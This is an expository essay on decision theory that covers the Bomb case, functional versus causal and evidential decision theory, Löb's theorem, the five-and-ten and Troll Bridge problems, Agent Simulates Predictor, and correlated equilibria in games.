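so taking Left is worth the risk if D is less than 100/e. When e is one in a trillion trillion, the limit is 10²⁶ dollars, or a hundred trillion trillion. An agent who puts the loss at $10 million should regard the risk as costing her far less than a trillionth of a cent. For her, Left would remain the better choice as long as the predictor erred less than once in 100,000 times. Someone who thinks that no amount of money can justify any added risk of death would pay the $100, but people routinely accept much larger risks to save less.

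After she reads the note, taking Left means death, so evidential and causal decision theorists take Right. A functional decision theorist takes Left, because she is still evaluating the policy. If she is the sort of agent who takes Left even after reading the note, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb there, whereas an agent who would take Right almost certainly has to pay $100.

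### What the predictor was predicting

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory*, used the Bomb case to reopen the debate about the theory. Stuart Armstrong, who defends a version of the theory, replied that the case doesn't specify whether the predictor's simulated agent reads the same note as the real one. If she does, the predictor must have written the note before knowing what the simulated agent would do, so it contains no information about whether there is a bomb. If she reads no note, she is not in the same situation as the real agent.

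Armstrong distinguishes predictors of what *will* happen from predictors of what *would have* happened. The predictor in the original Newcomb problem forecasts the agent's act in the situation she will face, and does nothing in response that she can see. The note in the Bomb case is informative only if the predictor instead forecasts how the agent would respond if she read that Left held a bomb. The predictor leaves the bomb and the note if she would take Right, but leaves neither if she would take Left, in which case the situation it imagined never arises.

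*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) specifies in its version of the case, "Bomb*", that the agent can see the bomb and that the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing it. Taking the harmless box covers her living room in glitter instead of costing her $100.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Functional Decision Theory* proposed taking Left unless there is evidence of a bomb. How well this policy works depends on whether the predictor simulates the agent with or without the note. If the simulation has no note, the policy works very well. The predictor expects her to take Left and almost always leaves Left empty, and in the rare case of an error she reads the note and pays $100 to take Right. If the simulation includes the note, the policy makes her take Right in the simulation, so the predictor puts a bomb in Left and she has to pay the $100.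 Functional decision theory therefore recommends the fatal policy of taking Left despite the note only if the predictor simulates how she responds to it.

### Judging the act

MacAskill rejects functional decision theory because it violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. She does not need to calculate expected value. If certainty about a bomb seems unrealistic, he thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would suffice.

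Doubt about the note can matter more than this suggests. Suppose the agent knows she would take Left even after reading the note, and thinks there is one chance in a billion that someone would forge such a note when Left was empty. A forgery is then a million billion times as likely as a mistake by the predictor. Given those beliefs, an evidential or causal theorist would take Left too. MacAskill's case has to exclude such doubts. Bomb* excludes them by stipulation, although its author notes that anyone who met such a situation in real life should wonder whether they had gone mad.

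A common defence of functional decision theory is that the agent facing the bomb has had extremely rare bad luck, and that losing a good bet does not show a gambler was wrong to make it. But a gambler who has lost cannot take her money back, while this agent still has a choice after learning the result and can avoid harm by paying $100.

Schwarz makes the same objection with lower stakes. Someone can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer, and will never face a similar choice again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under functional decision theory, the person should not pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed in this way. Schwarz finds this irrelevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

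Bentham's Bulldog extends the gap between prediction and act to thirty years. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later for no benefit. A functional decision theorist who values being awake should cut off her leg when the time comes, long after the predictor woke her.

Both sides appeal to how well their agents do, but they compare different groups. Among people already reading the note or facing the blackmailer, those who give in do better. If we also include people who never end up in these situations, those who would refuse do better on average. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives the best results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and admits that there is no neutral proof that this is the right test. MacAskill and Bentham's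 Bulldog use the distinction that two-boxers already draw in Newcomb's problem between the disposition worth having and the rational act.

Functional decision theorists do not always have better lives than causal decision theorists, even when we take into account how they came to be in their situations. Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather exist miserably than not exist at all. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. Causal decision theorists in his position do not have children and are happier.

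### Judging the policy

Soares defends taking only one box even when the agent can see that both are full in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an email exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To decide what to show the agent, a predictor has to imagine her in situations that may never arise, and her behaviour in an imagined situation helps determine whether it becomes real. If she would take Left even after reading the note, a perfect predictor cannot consistently leave her the note and the bomb. Soares summarises this as "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked".

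This is correct about a perfect predictor, but it does not help the agent who is looking at a real bomb, a situation that is possible only because MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes. The defence then has to rest on the average outcome. Out of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns to death and the rest save $100 each. Critics object that the agent who sees the bomb already knows she is the one who will burn if she takes Left.

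Judging policies differs from choosing the act that would be the best news. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: there are no termites and it expects her to pay, or there are termites and it expects her to refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays.

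Let t be the probability of termites, and suppose for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. The expected losses from the two policies are

Pay on receiving the letter: 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t)

Refuse on receiving the letter: 1,000,000t

Refusing costs less, because an agent's policy affects when the letter arrives but not whether her house has termites. An agent who refuses gets the letter only when her house is infested. Causal decision theorists also refuse, since paying doesn't remove termites.

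Armstrong compares the Bomb case with an attack by an extortionist who encrypts a company's data and demands $100 to release it. If the company refuses, it loses its data, but the extortionist has wasted an attack and drawn the attention of the police. The extortionist therefore attacks only companies that it expects to pay, and will rarely attack one that never pays. If it misjudges such a company once, the company loses its data, but Armstrong still considers refusal a good policy. He included the wasted attack and the police attention to give the extortionist a reason to spare those who refuse, whereas MacAskill's predictor has no stated motive.

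The comparison makes taking Left easier to understand, since people often admire those who refuse to pay extortionists. But they may admire this partly because a real company that refuses discourages the next attack. MacAskill removed that benefit by making the agent the last person in the universe. Game theorists have also long disagreed about whether it is rational to honour a commitment once doing so is no longer beneficial. Armstrong accepts this, and doubts that the word "rational" settles whether we should judge the act or the policy.

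Schwarz has another explanation of why refusing blackmail seems sensible. An agent with enough pride may prefer to ruin both herself and the blackmailer rather than give in. Refusing is then rational under causal decision theory, and blackmailers who know what she is like will leave her alone. A designer who wants an agent to succeed could give her such preferences without changing her decision theory. This explanation works less well for the Bomb case, because the predictor is dead and there is nobody to defy.

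### Keeping an earlier commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to end the stalemate by giving up the claim that taking Left is the rational act. Everyone agrees that an agent who can commit in advance to refusing blackmail should do so. The essay proposes making one general commitment now, to act in every such situation in whatever way it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self, just as people get up early because they resolved to the night before. She can admit that the choice is terrible when considered on its own.

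This argument supports the same advice as functional decision theory with fewer assumptions. But it gives an agent no reason to follow that advice if she had made no such commitment when the predictor examined her. Soares had already noticed that causal decision theorists will readily make commitments for problems that begin in the future, but not for those that began in the past. It is also unclear how binding a resolution can be. If the agent can still take Right, she has to decide whether to keep her resolution, whereas Schwarz's automaton would have no such decision to make.

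### The chance of being the simulation

Some functional decision theorists reply that she cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Neal makes a similar argument about predictors who simulate the agent. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the case can stipulate that the simulation is unconscious. A commenter on LessWrong objects that if the real agent can tell that she is conscious and the simulation is not, this difference could affect her choice and make the simulation a poor guide to it.

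Suppose she cannot tell whether she is real or simulated, the predictor simulates her reading the note, and she cares what happens to the real agent. If she is disposed to take Left, the simulated agent always reads the note, but the real one reads it only when the predictor errs. So when she reads it, she should be almost certain that she is in the simulation, where taking Left gives the real agent a free and empty box. If she is disposed to take Right, the simulated agent and the real one both read the note, and she should think there is about a 50% chance that she is real. Taking Left would then mean an expected loss of D/2 for her and an expected saving of about $50 for the real agent.

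Each act still supports itself after she reads the note. A causal decision theorist who reasons this way could take Left without adopting functional decision theory. But she is no longer certain that the bomb in front of her is real, so the reply avoids MacAskill's principle by changing his case.

### When a prediction depends on the agent's procedure

Functional decision theory also needs an account of when a prediction depends on the function that the agent computes. MacAskill points out that a predictor may know only that the agent is Scottish, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run anything like her decision procedure, so the theory seems to imply that she should take both boxes. Yet the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. If we gradually make the predictor more sophisticated until it fully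 simulates her, the theory's recommendation must switch to one-boxing at some point, perhaps because of a tiny change.

It may not even be definite what the agent's procedure is. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator does not. If the sign means "positive" abroad, the two machines compute the same thing and write it differently, but if it means "negative" there too, they compute different things. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines determines which description is correct. If he is right, nothing in the predictor's machinery determines whether she ran the agent's procedure or a different one.

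Armstrong gives up on defining when two procedures are the same. His agent looks for a correspondence between her possible choices and the predictor's output that she can check and exploit. The calculators correspond once we relabel the signs, which is all she needs. A simulation of her corresponds to her choice, so she takes one box. Her nationality stays the same whichever choice she makes, so she takes both boxes against the predictor of Scots. If she finds no usable correspondence, she follows causal decision theory. Armstrong accepts that the advice will flip as predictors become more sophisticated, and that two agents facing the same predictor may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding such correspondences.

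## Predictors that reason about the agent's program

Applying functional decision theory requires knowing when a prediction depends on the agent's procedure. This question becomes more precise if the agent is a computer program and the predictor has its source code. A *logical predictor* makes its prediction by running the program or proving things about it.

Let A() be the agent's program and U() a program that computes the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, U() can run A() once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and again to find out which boxes the agent takes. Two runs of the same deterministic program have the same output, so it is logically impossible for the prediction to differ from the choice, which is the strong premise the correct-prediction rule needs. But new difficulties arise when a program reasons about its own output, and most of them come from a theorem in mathematical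 logic.

### Proof, consistency and Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. A statement is *provable* if it can be derived from the axioms in finitely many steps. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard formal system for whole numbers. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, PA can also prove statements about what programs do and about what PA itself proves. If a program stops with a certain output, PA can prove this by working through each step of the program's run.

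A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement. As an essay in Inference explains, the logician Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself is not provable. A system that proves this sentence is inconsistent, so in a consistent system the sentence is true but unprovable. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

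*Löb's theorem*, published in 1955, states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. We might expect PA to trust its own proofs and accept "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P. In fact it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's result:

1. Suppose that PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that P is not provable in PA.
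3. If PA can't prove P, adding "P is false" can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts PA, which means that PA proves P.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Its program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes $10, it gets y". If the program finds such a proof with x greater than y, the agent takes the $5. If the search ends without one, the agent takes the $10.

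The agent seems certain to take the $10. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent's search finds the proof, and it takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true too.
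4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem, it proves P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The statement that taking the $10 would yield nothing is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Researchers call this a *spurious* proof. The agent won't find a mistake by thinking further, because the proof is valid, or learn otherwise from experience, because it never tries taking the $10.

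*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument rests on a confusion between "P is provable" and "the agent's search finds a proof of P". The two differ, since a proof might be too long for the search to find. However, the argument still holds if the search is long enough, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of limited length.

An agent that searches short proofs first and acts on the first payoffs it proves will take the $10, because the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is very short. But replacing U() with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse would make the genuine proofs longer and hardly change the length of the spurious one.

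Uncertainty about the act doesn't reliably help. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an agent that will take the better of two acts only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that act, it should believe that it is damaged and pay to have itself reset. This conditional probability is well defined, but it describes what happens when a damaged agent takes the act, not a working one. Forcing the agent to try each act at random has a similar flaw. An employer who can read an applicant's program may overlook a theft that would happen only as a rare random experiment, but would never hire an applicant who stole routinely.

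The five-and-ten problem has no outside predictor, and the agent correctly predicts its own act. Both the correct-prediction rule and ratifiability select the $10 if they use the real payoffs. The agent goes wrong earlier, when it calculates a false payoff for the act it doesn't take.

### Playing chicken with one's own proofs

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes an agent that avoids spurious proofs by means of a *chicken rule*: if it can prove that it will not do some act, it does that act at once. Otherwise it finds a provable payoff for each act and chooses the highest. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a forerunner of functional decision theory.)

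If the system proves only true statements, it can never prove that this agent will not do a given act, since the agent would then do it. This rules out the spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, because the system also proves that taking the $10 yields $10, and the two proofs together would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove from U() alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one box. In effect, it follows the correct-prediction rule, because it has proved that its act and the prediction match.

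Soares and Fallenstein present an algorithm with similar protection built in. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to one. If the algorithm could prove that it would not return a certain policy, it could also prove that returning that policy leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false supposition. That second proof would be a reason to return the policy.

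The protection disappears when the algorithm evaluates some other program. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. Because the program never outputs Med, "If the program outputs Med, it gets 3" is provable, and the algorithm may recommend Med. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is also an agent that could have chosen otherwise.

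### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule leads to a different problem, discovered by Sam Eisenstat. In the version in *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest case, the troll does this exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross** | 10 | −10 |
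| **Stay** | 0 | 0 |

Hardly any mathematician doubts that PA is consistent, so a program that simply crossed would get 10.

The agent in the story looks for proofs of what each act would yield and does the act with the highest provable payoff. It can easily prove that staying yields 0. It therefore crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10, or perhaps 0 if it breaks ties that way. The following argument takes place within PA:

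1. Suppose that the agent crosses.
2. Suppose also that PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
3. Since the agent crosses, it must have found a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0. PA can also prove that the agent crosses, by retracing its program. So PA proves that the agent gets two different payoffs, which makes PA inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
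5. So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, "crossing yields −10" is provable.

The agent finds this proof and stays put. Staying is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. But the agent's reason is much stranger than the lack of a safety proof, because it has also proved that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed.

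Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has a safe act worth 5 and a risky act worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. He used it against Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "X implies not-Y", then Y would have happened if X had been true. Here, PA proves that the risky act yields 0 and has no proof that it yields anything else, but the natural answer is that it would have yielded 10.

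In the probabilistic version, the agent can weigh risks, so it ought to do better. It gives every provable statement a probability of 1. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and stays if it gives staying a probability of 0. Otherwise, it chooses the act with the higher evidential value, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because the agent gave crossing a probability of 0.

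Suppose that "crossing yields −10" is provable. The evidential value of crossing is then −10, which is worse than 0, so the agent would cross only if it had given crossing a probability of 0. In that case the troll blows up the bridge. The statement is therefore again true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem makes it provable.

The agent refuses to cross no matter how small it thinks the risk is. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile for anyone less than 99.99999% sure that the bridge would blow up. This agent would still refuse, because it is certain of an explosion conditional on crossing.

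Experience may not help either. Suppose an agent plays repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random to learn what happens, and the troll also blows up the bridge on those occasions. An agent that uses *logical induction*, a method for gradually improving one's probabilities for mathematical statements, may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it discovers the proof and stops crossing. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning avoids this problem if it starts out confident that crossing is good.

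### Is the agent wrong to stay?

*Troll Bridge* compares the agent to someone who refuses to smoke because a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion because it would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge, so crossing is a sign of disaster. On this reading, the fault is in evidential reasoning. The agent treats "I cross" as something it has observed and infers what must have made it cross. Eisenstat points to the same step in the proof. Reasoning from the act to the proof search behind it is valid, but someone asking what would happen if they acted differently should cut the link between the act and its causes.

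A commenter defended the agent's reasoning. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should not cross. An outsider who knew the program and saw the agent cross would be right to reason this way.

The reply in the comments was that an agent should not presume its own insanity when it considers an alternative. A chess player who thought "I would have to be mad to make that move, so I would play the rest of the game badly" might reject a good move without examining it, even though the move would look mad only because the player never makes it. The commenter was not persuaded that Troll Bridge is like this, because in Troll Bridge the agent can show that crossing would be insane before working out the consequences. He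 asked whether someone who jumps off a roof only after falsely proving it wise is choosing to be insane by jumping.

Both sides have a point. The outsider's inference is correct about this program but is a poor guide to writing it. The program treats a proof that crossing is bad as a decisive reason not to cross, so it crosses only if PA is inconsistent. If it did not treat such a proof as decisive, the proof would fail at the third step.

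The troll makes no mistake about the agent, and the agent correctly expects to stay. An agent that compares what provably goes with each act, as the correct-prediction rule does in the Newcomb program, prefers 0 to −10, so it stays and forgoes the 10. Ratifiability does not select crossing either. Suppose the probabilistic agent assumes it cannot influence whether its logic is sound. Given that it stays, its logic is almost certainly sound, and crossing would have yielded about 10. Given that it crosses, the Löbian proof makes it certain that its logic has failed, and staying would have been better by 10. Neither act is ratifiable, as in Death in Damascus, although here nobody is trying to outguess the agent.

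Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory in a broad sense that includes any theory that evaluates acts by separate beliefs about what they would bring about. An agent using such a theory can have a proof that it will get −10 if it crosses and still expect that crossing *would* yield 10. It might then cross despite the proof, so one can't infer in PA from its crossing that PA is inconsistent.

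Abram Demski thinks this gives the agent too much freedom. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose expectations about what an act would bring about differ from its expectations conditional on the act. Demski therefore wants the two to match in the agent's actual situation, but lets them differ in a merely supposed one. Suppose both expectations start at 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Within the supposition that PA has proved crossing bad, the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the expectation about what crossing would bring about stays at 10. The agent would still cross, and the bridge would hold. The proof therefore fails, and both expectations for crossing remain at 10.

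This would solve the problem if something kept the two expectations equal in ordinary cases without forcing them to be equal under every supposition. Demski had not constructed a theory that does this. A troll could also punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide evidentially, so it would be obvious that nobody should cross.

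### Agent Simulates Predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's trouble comes from knowing too much about the predictor, rather than from reasoning about itself as in Troll Bridge. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, but it understands in general how the agent makes decisions. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

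The agent therefore works out what the predictor will do, and so learns whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without any detailed simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had been a simpler program that always took only the opaque box, the predictor could easily have proved that, and the agent would have got $1,000,000.

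*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two formal systems, PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, and can prove that everything PA proves about numbers is true. In the version where the agent fails, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length, and the agent searches all PA proofs. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and does the first act for which it finds one.

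1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can retrace it and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000. It proves nothing better for either act, so the agent takes both.
4. ZFC can follow this reasoning in a short proof, so the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes and leaves the box empty.

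If the agent and the predictor exchange proof systems, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs of limited length and the predictor searches all PA proofs, the agent takes one box and gets the million. ZFC proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that the prediction will match its act without first working out what the prediction will be. It proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

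The predictor is correct in both versions, and the correct-prediction rule selects one box in both. In the first version, the agent has already computed the prediction, so it compares the two acts given that prediction, as the ratifiability test does, instead of comparing the outcomes in which act and prediction match. Taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one is not, so in this case ratifiability costs the agent $999,000.

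The predictor in Drescher's problem correctly predicts what the agent does. It would have been wrong if the agent had taken one box and the prediction had stayed the same, but that never happens. So the problem doesn't assume, as one commenter complained, that the predictor both does and doesn't predict correctly.

Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards a different kind of agent. A commenter on the formal version adds another defence, which is that PA cannot prove the predictor's stronger system consistent, so the agent has no proof that the prediction will be correct. The commenter was still troubled that PA proves that one box yields $0 but not that it yields $1,000,000, and would have found it less arbitrary if PA proved neither or both.

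Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which the ability to predict is again a handicap. A person and a program that can simulate them each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person writes 9, expecting the program to predict this. The program does, and its best response is to write 1.

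The agent might escape by deciding to take one box before it has computed the prediction. To have a good reason for this, it would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but only after verifying that the predictor will be right. There may be no such moment for agents that search for proofs. An agent that plays many rounds could instead learn from experience. If the predictor simulates the agent successfully whenever the agent avoids demanding computations, the agent can discover that thinking less and taking one box leads to full boxes.

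### Treating the prediction as an effect

With a general principle for what to hold fixed when comparing acts, an agent would know when each reading of the rule applies. Demski once proposed such a principle, the *Law of Logical Causality*. Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning that the event occurred would change the probability the agent gives to that act.

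Demski derived the law from ratifiability. An agent that requires ratifiability already takes its own choice into account, so, as in the tickle defence, it learns nothing new about what it will do from earlier influences such as a lesion. An event can still be informative about the act only if it contains information the agent lacks. The obvious example is a prediction by someone who knows the agent better than it knows itself. In such cases, evidential and causal decision theory can still disagree even if the agent requires ratifiability, unless the causal theorist treats the prediction as an effect.

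Suppose taking only the opaque box costs 1, and a full box is worth 10. If the predictor knows only the agent's own probability p of taking one box, and fills the box with that probability, then taking one box is worth 10p − 1 and taking both is worth 10p. The agent already knows p, so it learns nothing about its act from the prediction, and it takes both. If the predictor knows the act itself, taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 0. Under the law, the agent should then treat the prediction as an effect of its act, so it takes one box. Similarly, Tereza should treat an infallible Death's whereabouts as an effect of where she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the fare. Under the law, the correct-prediction rule applies when the predictor knows more about the act than the agent does, and ratifiability applies otherwise.

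This appealing way of dividing the cases fails for the termite letter, which a perfect predictor sends only if either the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both. Suppose the agent has received the letter and is not certain whether it will pay. Learning that there are termites would make it certain that it will refuse. Under the law, it therefore treats the termites as an effect of refusing and pays $1,000 to prevent them, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

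Troll Bridge exposes the same weakness. If the probabilistic agent's logic were inconsistent, it could prove that it would not cross, and the chicken rule would make it cross. Learning of an inconsistency would therefore change its probability of crossing. Under the law, it must then treat the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of its act, so it doesn't cross, to avoid making arithmetic inconsistent. When a commenter raised this case, Demski agreed that the law seems to have a problem there, and suspected that the case lies outside the conditions that justify it. One of those conditions is that the environment must respond to an act in the same way whether or not the agent does it as a random experiment. That would exclude the troll, but not the sender of the termite letter, who cares only about what the agent does.

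### Comparing policies without impossible suppositions

Schwarz asks why functional decision theorists don't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", instead of supposing the mathematical falsehood that a program outputs something it doesn't. Some agents do choose A, so the supposition is an ordinary possibility and nothing absurd follows from it. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it favours taking one box, because the predictor would have recognised the kind of agent that does so. In Troll Bridge, some agents cross because they have weighed the risk and others because their logic has failed. The supposition doesn't specify which of them the agent should imagine being, and the advice depends on that choice.

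Vanessa Kosoy's *Disambiguative Decision Theory*, presented in 2025, also compares whole policies. It grew out of infra-Bayesianism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced the framework as a way to handle environments that are too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe exactly, and environments that can simulate what the agent will do later. An infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst of its hypotheses instead of averaging over them.

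In Kosoy's theory, each hypothesis covers both what the agent does and what happens to it. To evaluate a policy, the agent calculates the expected loss under each hypothesis, counting any outcome that contradicts the policy as zero loss. It chooses the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let the loss be the shortfall from $1,001,000.

| | Hypothesis: takes one box, as predicted | Hypothesis: takes both, as predicted | Worst loss |
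|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy: take one box** | $1,000 | $0 (contradicts the policy) | $1,000 |
| **Policy: take both** | $0 (contradicts the policy) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The agent takes one box, which agrees with the correct-prediction rule. It ignores outcomes that conflict with the policy it is evaluating, so it never has to consider what would follow if a one-boxing program took both boxes.

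Under the theory, the agent should also refuse to pay when the termite letter arrives, because each policy's worst expected loss equals its ordinary expected loss, and refusing has the lower expected loss.

The theory has more trouble when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, one holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If the second box is empty, the agent always takes both. An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million can't rule out the hypothesis that she would take both. On that hypothesis she sees an empty box and takes both, which is consistent with her policy. Her worst loss is $1,000,000 whether her policy is to leave the $1,000 or to take it, so the theory ranks the two policies equally.

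If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, repeating the problem removes the difficulty. An agent that would take both boxes will eventually see a full box and take both, which contradicts the policy of taking one. Kosoy proves more generally that if the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations with zero probability, her theory and functional decision theory recommend the same policies after enough repetitions. She considers the condition natural because an agent that observed something supposedly impossible should conclude that it had misunderstood the problem.

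Repetition can also overcome self-supporting beliefs. In another of Kosoy's examples, a predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. Button C pays $3. Buttons A and B each pay $4, but only if the predictor expects that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way. An agent who believes she would have pressed C expects nothing from A or B, so she should press C under both evidential and causal decision theory. Kosoy's theory compares whole policies, and with enough repetitions it favours always pressing A or always pressing B.

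Adding the same amount to every loss can change the theory's advice, an odd feature that Kosoy acknowledges. This happens because a contradictory outcome always counts as a loss of zero, so shifting the other losses changes how they compare with it. She has a variant without this feature, but thinks it is incompatible with learning because tiny changes in probability can abruptly change the variant's advice.

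## Equilibria among players who predict one another

In most prediction problems one side predicts and the other acts, but in a game every player does both. Each player has her own payoffs and chooses based on what she expects the others to do. The two readings of "best given that the prediction is correct" then lead to different definitions of an *equilibrium*, a combination of acts or beliefs that the players have no reason to abandon.

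The players are Ann and Bob. Ann's payoff for doing a when Bob does b is u(a, b), and Bob has payoffs of his own. In each player's payoffs, the other's act takes the place of the prediction.

### Nash and correlated equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of acts, pure or mixed, in which no player could do better by changing only her own act. *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan 2024) notes that such an equilibrium results when every player predicts the others perfectly and makes the best response to her beliefs. The definition applies the second reading of the rule to all the players at once, so in the prisoner's dilemma mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium and mutual cooperation is not.

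The players' acts are independent in a Nash equilibrium, so Ann learns nothing about Bob's act from her own. The game theorist Robert Aumann dropped this restriction in 1974. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) illustrates the difference with a game called Hawk and Dove. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob plays Dove | Bob plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Dove** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
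| **Ann plays Hawk** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. In the third, each player independently plays Dove with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67.

Suppose a referee draws a pair of acts at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only her own act. The probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium* if neither player could gain by disobeying. Suppose, for example, the referee draws Dove for both players half the time and each of the two Hawk–Dove pairs a quarter of the time. If Ann hears "Hawk", she knows that Bob heard "Dove", so obeying gives her 7 and disobeying gives her 6. If she hears "Dove", Bob heard "Dove" with probability 2/3. Dove and Hawk then both have an expected payoff of about 4.67, so she has no reason to disobey. Each player averages 5.25,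 more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

In general, a joint probability distribution P over the players' acts is a correlated equilibrium if, for every act a that Ann might do and every alternative a′,

Σ P(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a) · u(a′, b), summing over Bob's acts b,

and the same holds for Bob. This is Skyrms's definition of a ratifiable act, with Bob's acts as the states. Ann uses a as evidence about Bob, then holds those beliefs fixed while she considers a′.

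Players can be at a correlated equilibrium without the referee. In 1987 Aumann argued that they are at one if it is common knowledge that they are rational. Skyrms traces this result to ratifiability, which Aumann had used without singling it out. Each player expects to receive some private information and then to maximise her expected utility, so by the ratifiability lemma she is certain that she will do a ratifiable act. If this is true of every player and they share their probabilities, those probabilities satisfy the condition above. If their probabilities differ, each player satisfies the condition only according to her own probabilities, which Aumann called a subjective correlated equilibrium. If they share their probabilities and also already know what they are going to do, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

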